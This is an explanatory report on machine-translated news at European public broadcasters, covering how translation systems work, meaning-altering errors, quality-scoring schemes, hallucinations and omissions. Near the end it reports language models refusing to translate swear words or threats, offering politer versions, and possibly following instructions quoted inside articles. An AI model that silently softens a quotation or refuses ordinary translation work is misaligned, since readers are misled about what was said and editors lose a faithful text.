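# Machine-translated news from public broadcasters: how meaning goes wrong and what oversight catches it

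## Who publishes machine-translated news and how it is made

Machine translation uses software to translate text from one language into another. Journalists have long used it to follow foreign media. More recently, some public broadcasters, which are funded through a licence fee, a tax or a grant, have begun to publish with it. They translate stories by their own or a partner's reporters into languages for which they have few reporters or none. The main European examples are A European Perspective, a news exchange run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) for its members, and three BBC World Service websites in Polish, Hungarian and Romanian.

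The original story is the source text and its translation is the target text. A target text is faithful if it carries the meaning of the source text with nothing changed, added or lost. Translation researchers also call this adequacy or accuracy. Fluency is how natural the target text reads, whether or not it is faithful. Readers who do not know the source language can judge only the fluency, and current systems are very fluent. The translation company DeepL concedes in *One model to translate, one model to evaluate* that AI translations "look perfect, even when they're not". (DeepL was introducing a product that checks translations, so it had a reason to stress the point.)

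### From one newsroom to another

Suppose RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, wants to run a story by RTVE, the Spanish one. Both belong to the news exchange A European Perspective. According to Canavilhas (2022), who studied the exchange at the Portuguese broadcaster RTP in *Artificial intelligence in journalism*, either RTVE's staff share the story or the system picks it up in one of its regular searches. Software then sorts the text into labelled parts such as headline, lead, paragraphs and quotations.

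The text then goes to EuroVOX, the EBU's translation tool, which passes it to commercial services such as Microsoft's, Google's and DeepL's and returns the result. If the story is a video, speech recognition software first transcribes the speech, and any errors in the transcript are translated as if the speaker had said them. Translation software usually works in segments of a sentence or a paragraph.

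A person then checks the translation. When the exchange opened in 2021, a journalist at the newsroom that wrote the story quickly read the translation, and the newsroom that wanted the story usually checked it quickly again before publishing. Translators call correcting machine output "post-editing". Canavilhas found that editors corrected EuroVOX's output several times over eight weeks in 2021, when RTP's site carried 54 stories from the exchange.

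Such a check can catch more if the reviewer reads both languages. In bilingual review, someone compares the translation with the source text, while in target-only review, someone reads only the translation. The Irish example is easy to check because the journalist in Madrid reads Spanish and quite possibly English. A Finnish story translated for a Portuguese website is harder. The Finnish journalist may not read Portuguese, and the Portuguese editor almost certainly doesn't read Finnish, so both could approve the story without anyone having compared the two texts.

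Journalists who choose to use machine translation tend to avoid relying on it for languages they cannot read. Nurminen and Havumetsä (2026), in *'It's like talking about how I use a pencil'*, surveyed 68 Finnish journalists, mostly in 2024, and found that 62 used machine translation at work. But 72% would base a news item on a machine-translated text only if they knew the original language well or fairly well. The sample was small and the respondents volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for Finnish journalism as a whole. This habit is a sensible safeguard, but an exchange meant to bring in stories from languages the newsroom cannot read has to do without it or find a substitute.

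### How the software chooses its words

Brown and colleagues, who built early statistical translation systems, started from the idea that any sentence could be a translation of any other, "with some translations more probable than others" (quoted in Wlodarczyk Czubak, 2025, *How Has Machine Translation Changed the Work*). A neural translation system estimates those probabilities with a large network of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on millions of sentences paired with existing translations.

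The system produces the target text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Say the Spanish story contains the sentence "El ministro no descartó dimitir", which means that the minister did not rule out resigning. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the Spanish words into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. Another part, the decoder, combines those lists with the English produced so far and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The minister" it might give "did" 60%, "has" 15% and "ruled" 10%. The program picks a likely word, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation until it reaches an end marker. For a source text x and a target text of n words, y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

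P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

During training, the software has the reference translation. At each step it computes a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the correct next word, then adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the total penalty.

A general language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, also produces text word by word, but it is trained differently. Developers first train it to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, most of it unrelated to translation, and then train it to follow instructions. The user gives the model the Spanish article and asks for an English version, which the model generates as a continuation. It can take in a whole article at once, which helps to keep names and pronouns consistent. The distinction between the two kinds of system has become less clear. Soon after Nurminen and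 Havumetsä finished collecting data in June 2024, Google and DeepL both announced that they were adding language models to their translation tools.

This sort of training produces fluency more reliably than faithfulness. The system learns English from every English sentence in the training data, even a bad translation of the Spanish sentence beside it, and a general language model also learns from vast amounts of English with no Spanish beside it. But the system learns which English goes with which Spanish only from good pairs. Some pairs are bad, and machine translation adds more. CNTI (2025), a research centre on news and technology, points to evidence that unchecked AI translations are spreading misinformation on sites like Wikipedia and that developers then train new translation tools on them, with worse results.

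The penalty also does not depend on how much a word matters. Suppose the correct translation is "The minister did not rule out resigning". In training, the network gives "did" a probability of one half, with most of the rest on "ruled", which would lead to "The minister ruled out resigning". The penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the network instead gives "resigning" a probability of one half, with most of the rest on "quitting", the penalty for that word is also 0.69, even though "quitting" would barely change the meaning and "ruled" would reverse it.

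The English that the system has already produced also strongly influences its choice of the next word. If the source text contains something rare, the system may produce whatever usually follows in English, and the sentence will still read well. News contains a lot of rare material. BBC News Labs, the BBC's newsroom research team, says news is difficult for machines partly because new names of people and places keep appearing and models struggle to reproduce them.

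Machine translations are often faithful. The source text is the best clue to most words in the translation, so a system that learns to predict those words also learns a good deal about meaning. But when it gets the meaning wrong, the result tends to be just as readable.

### The European exchange

The EBU announced in January 2021 that 14 broadcasters had shared more than 120,000 articles in an eight-month pilot of its exchange. The public version started that July with ten broadcasters, including Finland's Yle and SWI swissinfo.ch, the Swiss service for audiences abroad. Estonia's ERR had joined by the following year. According to EBU (2022), just over 6,500 stories were shared on members' websites in the public version's first eight months.

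The fall from 120,000 to 6,500 probably reflects a difference in what was counted. The first number seems to cover everything that went into a common pool, and the second only what editors chose to show readers. More recent figures have the same kind of gap. The system collects nearly 3,000 stories a day, according to the EBU's *YEP News* (2025), whereas the EBU's *Polish Radio joins A European Perspective* (2025) gives an average of 53 contributed stories a day. The smaller number is the better starting point for planning editorial staff for such a service.

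Those 53 a day came to over 9,000 stories in roughly the first half of 2025. Partners republished them more than 13,500 times, for 2.2 million reads, or about 160 reads per republication. A mistranslation in a typical story would mislead few people, so few readers might notice and report it. Some newsrooms take much more from the exchange than others. By the EBU's count, the Belgian broadcaster RTBF republished 5,914 stories from its partners between July 2021 and mid-November 2024, nearly five a day.

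The exchange is still growing slowly. It had 20 member organisations in May 2023, and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Strengthening European Public Service Media in the Era of AI*, counts 22 organisations and partners in 18 countries as of July 2026. Papadopoulos is president of the Greek broadcaster ERT, one of the members. The EBU also runs a public website, YEP News, which publishes automatic translations in five languages. According to the site, these are replaced with a journalist-checked version where one exists. The Japanese broadcaster NHK has also put out machine-translated subtitles that no editor had reviewed.

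### The BBC's Polish, Hungarian and Romanian services

BBC News Polska opened in June 2025 as a 12-month pilot. Four native Polish speakers, hired from employers such as Reuters and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, choose and adapt existing BBC stories, as Tobitt reported in *Inside the pilot BBC World Service website using AI translation*. Their tool, which the BBC adapted from EBU technology, combines DeepL with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. The BBC uses it for text but not video. Translated stories appear alongside original journalism in Polish.

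The BBC had tried machine translation before, in its Spanish service for Latin America, its Portuguese service for Brazil and its French service for Africa. Journalists there used an internal system to produce a first draft, which a native speaker then improved. But this was an ad hoc process, separate from the software in which the BBC writes and publishes its stories. For Polish, the BBC wanted to make translation a standard step in that software, so that it could switch to a better engine without changing how people work.

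Fiona Crack, a senior BBC News executive, told Tobitt that no BBC journalism goes out unless journalists have seen and approved it. The rule is clear about who is responsible but doesn't specify how they should check the text. A journalist could follow it by comparing the Polish with the original line by line or by reading the Polish alone. The Polish team is better placed to compare the two than many members of the EBU exchange, because its material comes from inside the BBC and much of it is in English. But the team also rewrites stories and may add Polish data or a Polish expert, so a reviewer has to separate deliberate changes from the machine's mistakes.

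The BBC has judged the pilot a success, chiefly because of its audience. In a May 2026 statement, published by a broadcasters' trade association as AIB's *BBC World Service to launch Hungarian and Romanian services* (2026), it put Polska's average weekly reach at 537,000, and at 808,000 for the latest quarter. The BBC's Serbian service, which opened in 2018, reached about 600,000 people a week in 2024-25. The Polish figures cover the whole service, including original reporting and social media, so they don't show how many people came for translated articles. The statement contains no figure for accuracy.

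The results of that first year led the BBC to open two more pilots on the same model, in Hungarian on 16 June 2026 and in Romanian on 23 June. Romania Insider's *BBC launches Romanian-language service* (2026) counts the Romanian site as the World Service's 45th language service. Both teams use AI translation supervised by journalists and also produce their own reports. The BBC had ended its earlier Hungarian service in 2005 and its Romanian one in 2008, and machine translation is part of how it has returned to both languages.

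### Deutsche Welle and languages with less data

Translation systems have plenty of text to learn from in Polish, Hungarian and Romanian, but little in many other languages used by international broadcasters, which researchers call low-resource languages. The BBC and Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, worked on 16 low-resource language pairs in GoURMET, a 42-month EU-funded project with three universities. The broadcasters supplied training and test data from their archives, and native-speaking journalists evaluated the output.

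The project also showed how much such work depends on a few people. The pandemic left journalists with little time for evaluation. According to CORDIS's *Horizon 2020 project empowers biggest MT experiment in global news*, the project's collaborators in Myanmar disappeared during the development of the Burmese models, when academics there were leading protests against the military. By the end of the project, Deutsche Welle had built machine translation into plain X, a production service that also handles transcription, subtitling and voice-over, and was about to give it to its journalists. The BBC worked mainly on tools for use inside the newsroom, such as one for following foreign news stories as they develop, where a journalist sees a mistranslation before it can reach the public.

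### Reach, speed and money

Broadcasters usually give reach as their first reason for translating news by machine. The BBC presented its Polish service as an answer to a "storm of disinformation", and the EBU describes its exchange as a way for Europeans to see how other countries deal with the same problems. Several years earlier, BBC News Labs' *GoURMET* had argued that machine translation would help the language services grow by letting them share more stories and freeing journalists to report instead of translate.

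Slator's *BBC Machine Translation* reports that in a 2023 BBC News Labs test, machine translation followed by correction cut delivery time by about a third, especially between related languages. People presumably spend most of the remaining time checking and correcting, so a broadcaster that wants to save much more needs better output or has to check less.

Money is the more pressing reason at the BBC. The National Audit Office's *The BBC World Service's savings programmes* (2025) reports that the World Service's budget for 2025-26 was £358 million, 21% less in real terms than in 2021-22. Its savings programmes aimed to save £54.2 million by March 2026 and had cut about 480 posts by September 2025. In 2022-23 the Service ended radio output in 13 languages and television output in six. Its weekly audience fell by 14% between 2021-22 and 2024-25, to 313 million, although the BBC blamed part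 of the loss on outside factors.

BBC executives have described the Polish model as a cheap way to add languages, but the record does not show that machine translation is replacing the journalists who left. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair asked what the World Service would do with a larger government grant, and Crack began with Polska, a "slim-line service" that the BBC hoped to repeat in Hungarian and Romanian. Jonathan Munro, then interim head of BBC News, called it a more efficient business model. The pilot was funded from existing budgets. Budget pressure still matters, because a service that must stay small to exist cannot easily hire more reviewers when its output grows.

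Translation has so far contributed little to the World Service's total audience. That total recovered to 355 million a week by July 2026, according to AIB's *BBC achieves record-breaking global audience of more than half a billion* (2026). Polska's audience in its best quarter would be less than 0.25% of it. The BBC attributed the recovery to its shift to digital publishing and a run of big news stories.

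In the EBU exchange, each broadcaster pays for its own journalism and gets access to everyone else's. In a 2023 EBU brochure, Olle Zachrison of Swedish Radio called this pooling "a really efficient way of doing this financially". EU grants have supported the shared technology and coordination, and the first two came to just over €3.1 million, according to the same brochure.

### What broadcasters have published about errors

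The BBC and the EBU regularly publish figures for reach, reads and republications. The BBC's statement on its Polish pilot and the EBU's updates on its exchange do not give an error rate, such as the share of published translations that contain a serious mistake.

In a 2023 News Labs test, evaluators from the BBC's language teams corrected about 45,000 words of machine transcription and translation, working with Arabic, French, Brazilian Portuguese and Spanish. They timed themselves and scored each sample from 0 to 100. The standard was the work one might expect from a bright graduate on a first placement, with no major errors, some minor ones and a style that might need work. In a second round, they sorted their corrections into major errors, which could affect the meaning, minor errors, which needed fixing before the text was usable, and style improvements. News Labs then ranked the systems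 by score, correction time and number of major errors.

An editor would want such a test to report major errors per thousand words, but Slator's account describes the ranking without giving counts. News Labs declined to name the winning systems, and the evaluators disagreed to some extent. Even if the counts were available, they would cover drafts before correction and would not show how many errors remain after editing. The test also covered languages in which the BBC has large teams and the software tends to do well. It did not include Polish, Hungarian or Romanian.

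## Errors that change what a story says

A meaning-altering error leads a reader to believe something that is not in the source text. The error is critical if it could cause serious harm or if it misreports a central fact, for example by stating that a minister ruled out resigning when the minister did not.

Some critical errors add information that is not in the original or leave information out. Others mistranslate a passage, and in news these tend to concern whether something happened, how many people were involved, who did it, or who the source is.

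### What goes wrong in news

A lost negation can reverse a fact. German often puts *nicht* ("not") near the end of a sentence, so "Das Gericht hob das Verbot nicht auf" means that the court did not lift the ban. If the software drops *nicht*, the English becomes "The court lifted the ban". Nothing in that sentence would alert a reader, though an attentive one might notice the error if a later paragraph mentioned that the ban was still in force. A translation can also reverse the meaning without dropping a "not". Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, trained their annotators with an exercise in which "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" ("The dog ran outside") is mistranslated into good English as "The dog stayed inside".

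Numbers, dates and times can go wrong because similar words mean different things in different languages. The Spanish *billón* is a million million, so a public debt of "1,6 billones de euros" is 1.6 trillion euros, and translating it as "1.6 billion" makes it a thousand times too small. In German, *halb acht* is half past seven, but a British reader takes "half eight" to mean half past eight. An economics editor would probably question a national debt of 1.6 billion euros, but a press conference at half past eight would look plausible, as would a report of 17 injured people when the source has 71.

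A wrong name is hard to spot when it looks plausible. Polish surnames change with gender and grammatical case. "Zeznania Kowalskiej" is the testimony of a woman called Kowalska, and a translation that begins "Kowalski's testimony" attributes it to a man, perhaps her husband. Software translating an English story into Polish can also use the wrong place name, because Polish has one word for the country of Georgia (*Gruzja*) and another for the American state (*Georgia*). A Polish reader could catch the mistake if the story also mentioned Tbilisi or Atlanta.

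Software can also confuse who did what to whom. In German the object of a sentence can come first. "Den Minister kritisierte die Präsidentin scharf" means that the president sharply criticised the minister, because *den* marks the minister as the object. A translation that follows the German word order has the minister criticising the president. Kocmi and colleagues report that a translation system turned "Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben", which means that "you" or "they" postponed the meeting again yesterday, into "He postponed the meeting again yesterday". A reader of the English could notice the error only if the story contained no man who might be "he".

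Machine translation can easily lose a claim's attribution or degree of certainty, because some languages express these through the verb. French journalists use the conditional for claims they have not confirmed, so "Le ministre aurait reçu 50 000 euros" means that the minister reportedly received the money. German has a verb form for reported speech, so "Er habe nichts gewusst" in a news story means that he said he had known nothing. English has to add a word or two, such as "reportedly" or "he said". If the software leaves them out, "is accused of taking a bribe" can become "took a bribe", which may be defamatory as well as false. Nothing in the English sentence shows that words are missing, but a good editor can sometimes catch the error without the source text by asking who made the claim. If a serious accusation has no source, the editor has reason to check the original.

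Legal status is difficult to translate partly because countries organise criminal procedure differently. In Portugal an *arguido* is a formal suspect, whom prosecutors may never charge, but the translation "defendant" suggests that they have already done so. Sometimes the software picks the wrong word even though the target language has a suitable one, and describes an arrested person as charged, or a charged person as convicted. A reader may notice the mistake if they later read that the trial starts next month, but a two-line news alert probably contains no such clue.

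Mistranslations of ambiguous words are easiest to catch when the wrong meaning is absurd. Kocmi and colleagues found that a system had translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with *eingeben*, the German verb for entering data, and a German reader would notice the mistake. Errors are harder to catch when both meanings fit. To table a motion means to put it forward for debate in Britain but to postpone the debate in the United States, and a Polish reader would find either translation believable.

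Software can translate a quotation accurately and still misquote the speaker if the quotation was already a translation. Suppose a Hungarian minister gives a speech in Hungarian, the BBC quotes it in English, and the BBC's Hungarian service translates the English story. The quotation marks now enclose Hungarian words the minister never spoke. A bilingual reviewer would not catch this, because the Hungarian matches the English, but a reader who heard the speech might. The remedy is to quote from the original recording or transcript.

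### How annotators score severity

Translation companies and researchers often score errors with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts: a list of error types and a method for turning errors into a score. Before the evaluation, someone chooses which error types to use and how much each counts. An annotator then compares the translation with the source text, highlights each error, and gives it a type and a severity.

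MQM's error types fall into seven broad categories. The most important for news is accuracy, which covers additions, omissions and mistranslations. Accuracy here means that the translation matches the source text, whether or not the source is true. The Hungarian minister's misquotation would therefore carry no penalty.

WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, defines a minor error as an imperfection that does not affect the core message, such as awkward phrasing. A major error confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source. Many versions of MQM add a neutral level for matters of taste and a critical level for the worst errors.

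The penalty is a sum over all the errors. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a guide to MQM scoring, sets it out in this way:

penalty = sum of (number of errors × severity multiplier × weight of the error type)

The guide's multipliers are 0 for neutral errors, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. In its worked example, a translation has three minor errors of one type, seven minor errors of another, and two major errors of a type with double weight, so the penalty is 3 + 7 + (2 × 5 × 2) = 30.

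Evaluators usually convert the penalty to a rate per 1,000 words so that they can compare texts of different lengths. *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* (Gladkoff, Han and Gasova, 2025) gives the example of a client who allows five minor errors per 1,000 words, an allowance that one major error would use up.

WMT compares translation systems rather than checking individual jobs, and its weights are slightly different. WMT (2025) deducts 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error, 1 for any other minor error, 5 for a major error and a fixed 25 for an untranslated segment. It treats a critical error as a major one, so a translation that reports an acquittal as a conviction loses the same 5 points as one with a confusing sentence about a background detail.

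These weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), in which Freitag, Foster and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it best balanced stable system rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They were not measuring harm to readers. They also dropped the critical level because what counts as critical often depends on the context, and they expected annotators to find it too subjective. That choice is reasonable for comparing general-purpose systems, but a newsroom knows its context and can decide in advance that a wrong verdict or a wrongly named suspect is critical.

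WMT now mostly uses a lighter method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). The annotator highlights each error and marks it as minor or major, with a special tag for missing text. The annotator then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100, with the highlighted errors still in view. A score of 0 means the translation preserves no meaning, 33 means it preserves some, 66 means it preserves most, and 100 means both meaning and grammar are perfect.

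ESA is faster than MQM because annotators don't classify errors by type. They also don't need MQM training. Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English-to-German translations of the same 207 segments. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 seconds for MQM. ESA could help a broadcaster with only a few people who read a language, but the broadcaster would learn less about the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

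Annotators miss errors with either method. To check attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators highlighted the damaged passage only 56% of the time, and MQM annotators 76%, even though random words are much more conspicuous than a missing "not". ESA annotators did better when scoring, giving the damaged version a lower score than the original translation in 86% of cases.

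### Two translations of the same story

Suppose a Spanish broadcaster publishes this two-paragraph story:

> El tribunal no ha autorizado la extradición del empresario. La decisión se conoció el martes por la tarde.
>
> Su abogado dijo que estudiará la resolución con detalle. El Ejecutivo declinó hacer comentarios.

The court has not authorised the businessman's extradition, his lawyer will study the ruling, and the government has no comment. One system produces translation A:

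> The court has not given authorisation to the extradition of the businessman. The decision was known on Tuesday in the afternoon. His lawyer said he would study the ruling with detail. The Executive declined to make comments.

An annotator marks six minor errors of style: "given authorisation to", "was known", "on Tuesday in the afternoon", "with detail", "The Executive" and "make comments". The English is stiff, but a reader would come away with the right facts. A second system produces translation B:

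> The court has authorised the businessman's extradition. The decision became known on Tuesday afternoon. His lawyer said he would study the ruling in detail. The government declined to comment.

Translation B has one error, the missing "not", which the annotator marks as major. An editor who read only the English would almost certainly prefer B. With weights of 1 and 5, so does the scoring:

- Translation A: (6 × 1) + (0 × 5) = 6 penalty points
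- Translation B: (0 × 1) + (1 × 5) = 5 penalty points

B also wins under another set of weights. To score the errors that software finds, WMT in 2026 starts each segment at 100 and subtracts 2.5 for each minor error and 10 for each major one. If each paragraph is a segment, A scores 92.5 on both, while B scores 90 and 100, an average of 95.

An annotator using ESA could do better, because the final score is a judgment and not a sum. The training exercise tells annotators to give "The dog stayed inside" 20 out of 100 and an accurate but unnatural translation about 70. By that standard, A would score about 70, and B would score 20 and 100, an average of 60. But this advantage disappears in a longer story. If B had nine perfect paragraphs and one that scored 20, it would average 92 and beat a faithful translation that scored 90 throughout.

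Adding a critical level with a multiplier of 25 solves the problem for the two short translations, since B would then lose 25 points and A only 6, but not for a whole service. Suppose one system makes four minor errors per story and no critical ones, for an average penalty of 4. Another makes three minor errors per story and one critical error every 50 stories, for an average penalty of 3 + 25/50 = 3.5, so it ranks higher. A broadcaster that used the second system to translate all of the roughly 53 stories that members contribute to the European exchange each day would get about one critical error a day.

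Even with a larger multiplier, enough good style could still outweigh a false report, so broadcasters should count critical errors separately from the score. A test might report two critical errors in 200 stories and, separately, an average of four style points per story. Broadcasters can use the style average to estimate how much editing the translations need, and the error count to help judge whether they can safely publish them without a bilingual check.

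Some buyers of translation already judge serious errors in a similar way. Gladkoff and colleagues quote a large institutional client whose evaluators would fail a one-page translation for one major mistranslation and a seven-page translation for three or four, although a simple rate per page would allow seven. An editor would presumably reject a translated story of any length if it reported a court ruling as its opposite.

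There are two reasonable objections to counting critical errors separately. The first, raised by Freitag and colleagues, is that the judgments are subjective. A newsroom can reduce this problem by writing down examples and having a second person judge each case. The second is that critical errors are rare. When Gladkoff and colleagues surveyed quality managers, they asked mainly about minor errors because serious ones were too infrequent for reliable statistics. A small test that finds no critical errors is therefore weak evidence of safety, but any critical error it finds is worth investigating.

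### How often these errors occur

The broadest recent figures come from Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Annotators used ESA for 14 language pairs and judged about 19 translations in each, mostly by machines but usually including one by a person. The average number of major errors per segment ranged from 0.2 for English to Japanese to 2.0 for English to Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. A segment was usually a paragraph or more, of around 100 words. The results for European languages were as follows:

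| Language pair | Segment annotations | Minor errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English to Ukrainian | 7,562 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| English to Italian | 7,740 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 8,550 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| English to Russian | 7,600 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| English to Czech | 6,518 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| English to Estonian | 7,220 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| English to Serbian | 7,828 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
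| English to Icelandic | 7,676 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Czech to German | 8,691 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

These figures are a poor guide to how a good system would translate an ordinary news story, and they probably overstate its error rate. They combine news with other material, such as speech and social media posts, they average over weak and strong systems, and the organisers chose difficult texts. The systems have also changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall in 2025, and WMT's planned baselines for 2026 already included Gemini 3.6 Flash.

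The news part of the test was also unusual. For English, the organisers used only opinion pieces, because these tend to be more complex and literary than reports of events. The 14 pieces, about 8,900 words in total, probably contain fewer arrests, casualty figures and court rulings than the stories that broadcasters most need to get right. The Czech sample is closer to a broadcaster's output, with 38 news articles and about 8,600 words. On those articles, the best system scored 94.7 out of 100 for translation into Ukrainian and 88.8 for German. These averages are good but, as with translation B, they don't rule out a reversed fact.

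The annotations are uneven. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found that annotators had missed some obviously wrong words and marked some correct passages as errors. Annotators also seem to have penalised some translations heavily just for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya, they marked only 1.2 major errors per segment, although the best system scored less than 10 out of 100. This may be because an annotator can highlight an entire bad paragraph as a single error.

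In an older study that covered only news, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to annotate the output of leading 2020 systems on 130 English-to-German and 155 Chinese-to-English articles. Dividing the penalty for major errors by 5 gives a rough count of them. The best English-to-German system made about two major errors per article, while the best human translation had about one every two articles. For Chinese to English, the best system made about 11 per article and the best human translation had about seven.

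A professional translator is unlikely to have misreported seven central facts in every article. Many of those major errors must have been less serious, such as bad grammar or a confusing phrase. So even a reliable count of major errors in news would overstate the number of critical ones, by an amount nobody can work out from the totals.

Counts by type are harder to find. ESA doesn't record whether a major error was a lost negation, a wrong name or a missing "allegedly". WMT25 used MQM, which does record types, for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, but its ranking tables give only each system's total penalty. In WMT's 2026 task for error-detection software, participants may label the type of error, but the label does not affect their results.

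The usual MQM error types are too broad for a newsroom. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) defines a mistranslation as a translation that "does not accurately represent the source". This definition covers a reversed verdict and a wrong casualty figure, but also a slightly wrong word for a piece of furniture. An editor who wants to know how often a system turns "is accused of" into "did" needs a more specific list of error types.

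Researchers could produce such counts from existing data. WMT publishes the source texts, translations and human judgments from its 2025 test, so someone who reads Czech and German could sort the major errors in the Czech news articles into categories such as negation, numbers and names. A broadcaster could do the same with its editors' corrections if it keeps the machine's first draft alongside the published version.

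## Invented and missing text

Translation software can also add text that has no basis in the source, which researchers call a hallucination, or leave out source content, which they call an omission. They disagree about how much must be invented to count as a hallucination. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) reserve the word for information "completely unrelated to the input", while others count a single invented name.

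### How a system drifts from its source

A translation system produces each word based partly on the words it has already written, so one unsupported word can lead to more. The first usually appears where the system draws little from the source, perhaps because the source contains an unfamiliar name or garbled transcript.

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, give an example that could easily appear in a news story. They work for the translation company RWS, where a language model had to translate an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch. The English sentence did not name a country. The Dutch one said the programme was North Korea's. Vasileva and Sim report only the output, but the steps were probably something like this:

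1. The system correctly produced the Dutch for "the acceleration of the nuclear and ballistic missile programme".
2. The next word should have been *vormt* ("represents"). But "its" suggests an owner, and in news such a phrase often continues with *van* ("of") and the name of a country. The system chose *van*.
3. After *van*, a country was by far the likeliest continuation. Nothing in the source identified one, so the choice depended on what the system had learned from other texts, and it produced *Noord-Korea*.
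4. The rest of the English sentence was easy to translate, and the Dutch sentence ended correctly.

If the story was about Iran, the accusation in the translation was against the wrong country. A Dutch editor who read only that sentence would have no reason to doubt it.

### Loops, detached text and added details

A repetitive loop is the easiest kind of hallucination to spot. Vasileva and Sim show an Italian translation that consists of *aspetta* ("wait") over and over. Each repetition makes another more likely, because the text so far is mostly repetition. Once repetition is the most probable continuation, a program that always picks the most probable word keeps repeating until it reaches its length limit. A loop can start after a good translation, so it sometimes appears only at the end of a paragraph.

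Detached text is a translation that is entirely or mostly unrelated to the source. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), studied loops and detached text in neural systems built only for translation. For the 2022 paper, professional translators classified 3,415 translations by a small German-to-English system. Of these, 218 were detached and 86 were loops, according to *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024).

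Vasileva and Sim reused the hallucinations from that collection and found that one sentence, "The staff were very friendly and helpful", appeared 104 times as the translation of unrelated German sentences. They suspected that the data was artificial. But a system might well produce this pattern by itself if its training text contained many hotel reviews and it produced a common sentence whenever it got little information from the German.

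Small additions inside an otherwise correct sentence are much harder to find. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, found a model that translated "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into Chinese and added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Invention can also replace what the source says. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) describes a scientist who said in Chinese that some mice used to be diabetic and no longer were. In the English quotation, the mice "have never had diabetes but were given the disease". A careful editor might notice the contradiction, but someone reading quickly could take the sentence for a description of an experiment.

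Some additions are legitimate. Vasileva and Sim found translations that expanded "NSW" to New South Wales and replaced the British "A&E" with the Italian for "emergency room", as a good translator would. An editor therefore has to check whether words with no counterpart in the source explain something already there or state something new, rather than ban them all.

### How content goes missing

Readers can notice a loop or a strange sentence, but they usually can't notice an omission. Omissions can happen because the formula for a translation's probability doesn't require the system to use every source word. Some systems compare several complete translations and keep the one with the highest total probability. This favours short translations, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number below 1.

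Take the Spanish sentence "El tribunal condenó al alcalde, que niega los hechos", which means that the court convicted the mayor, who denies the allegations. Suppose that after "The court convicted the mayor" the system gives a comma a probability of 70% and a full stop 25%. If it continues, it gives "who", "denies", "the" and "allegations" 70% each and the final full stop 95%. From that point on, the two versions have these probabilities:

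- Without the denial: 0.25
- With the denial: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.16

A program that picks one word at a time would choose the comma and keep the denial, but one that compares whole translations would drop the denial. Developers usually adjust the scores for length, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Training data can also teach a system to omit text. When a news organisation publishes a story in two languages, its editors often shorten one version for readers who need less detail. If the training data pairs such versions as translations of each other, the system learns to leave out clauses.

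### When a language model does something else

Developers train general language models to answer questions, summarise documents and refuse some requests, so a model prompted to translate an article may do one of these instead. It may answer a headline phrased as a question, or follow an instruction quoted in an article about chatbots. It may also summarise a long article, which is particularly risky because the summary reads like a finished story.

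Wu and colleagues, from Tianjin University and Alibaba, therefore treat failure to follow the translation instruction as a separate category. Asked to translate "tbh i liked you blah blah blah" into Chinese, one model returned tidier English that began "Honestly, I liked you". Others translated into the wrong language, typically a similar one, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese, which any editor who knows the target language would catch.

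Vasileva and Sim looked for hallucinations in translations from a WMT test that annotators had scored between 0 and 10 out of 100. Most of the hallucinations they found were refusals or comments on the translation. Obscenities, threats and copyrighted material triggered refusals. One model responded to a swear word with "I apologize, but I don't feel comfortable translating that particular phrase" and offered to translate a politer version. Court reports and political stories often have to quote threats and insults, so a broadcaster should expect refusals there first. A published apology would be embarrassing, but readers would notice it. If the model had produced the politer version without comment, they would not have known that the quotation had been softened.

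Short fragments can also lead to added text. In one of Vasileva and Sim's examples, the fraction "1/3" was to be translated into Japanese, and the output included a note that no translation was needed, followed by a translation. News sites have many such fragments in captions, tables and scores.

Vasileva has since built a challenge set (a collection of texts chosen to provoke failures) covering refusal, hallucination and "overgeneration", a broader term for any extra text. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists it in the programme of the October 2026 conference in Budapest under the title "I'm Sorry, I Can't Translate That". Challenge sets help identify which texts cause problems, but not how often problems will occur. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) present 3,456 inputs that leading models struggle to translate, and warn that these examples "may not correspond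 to average or typical inputs".
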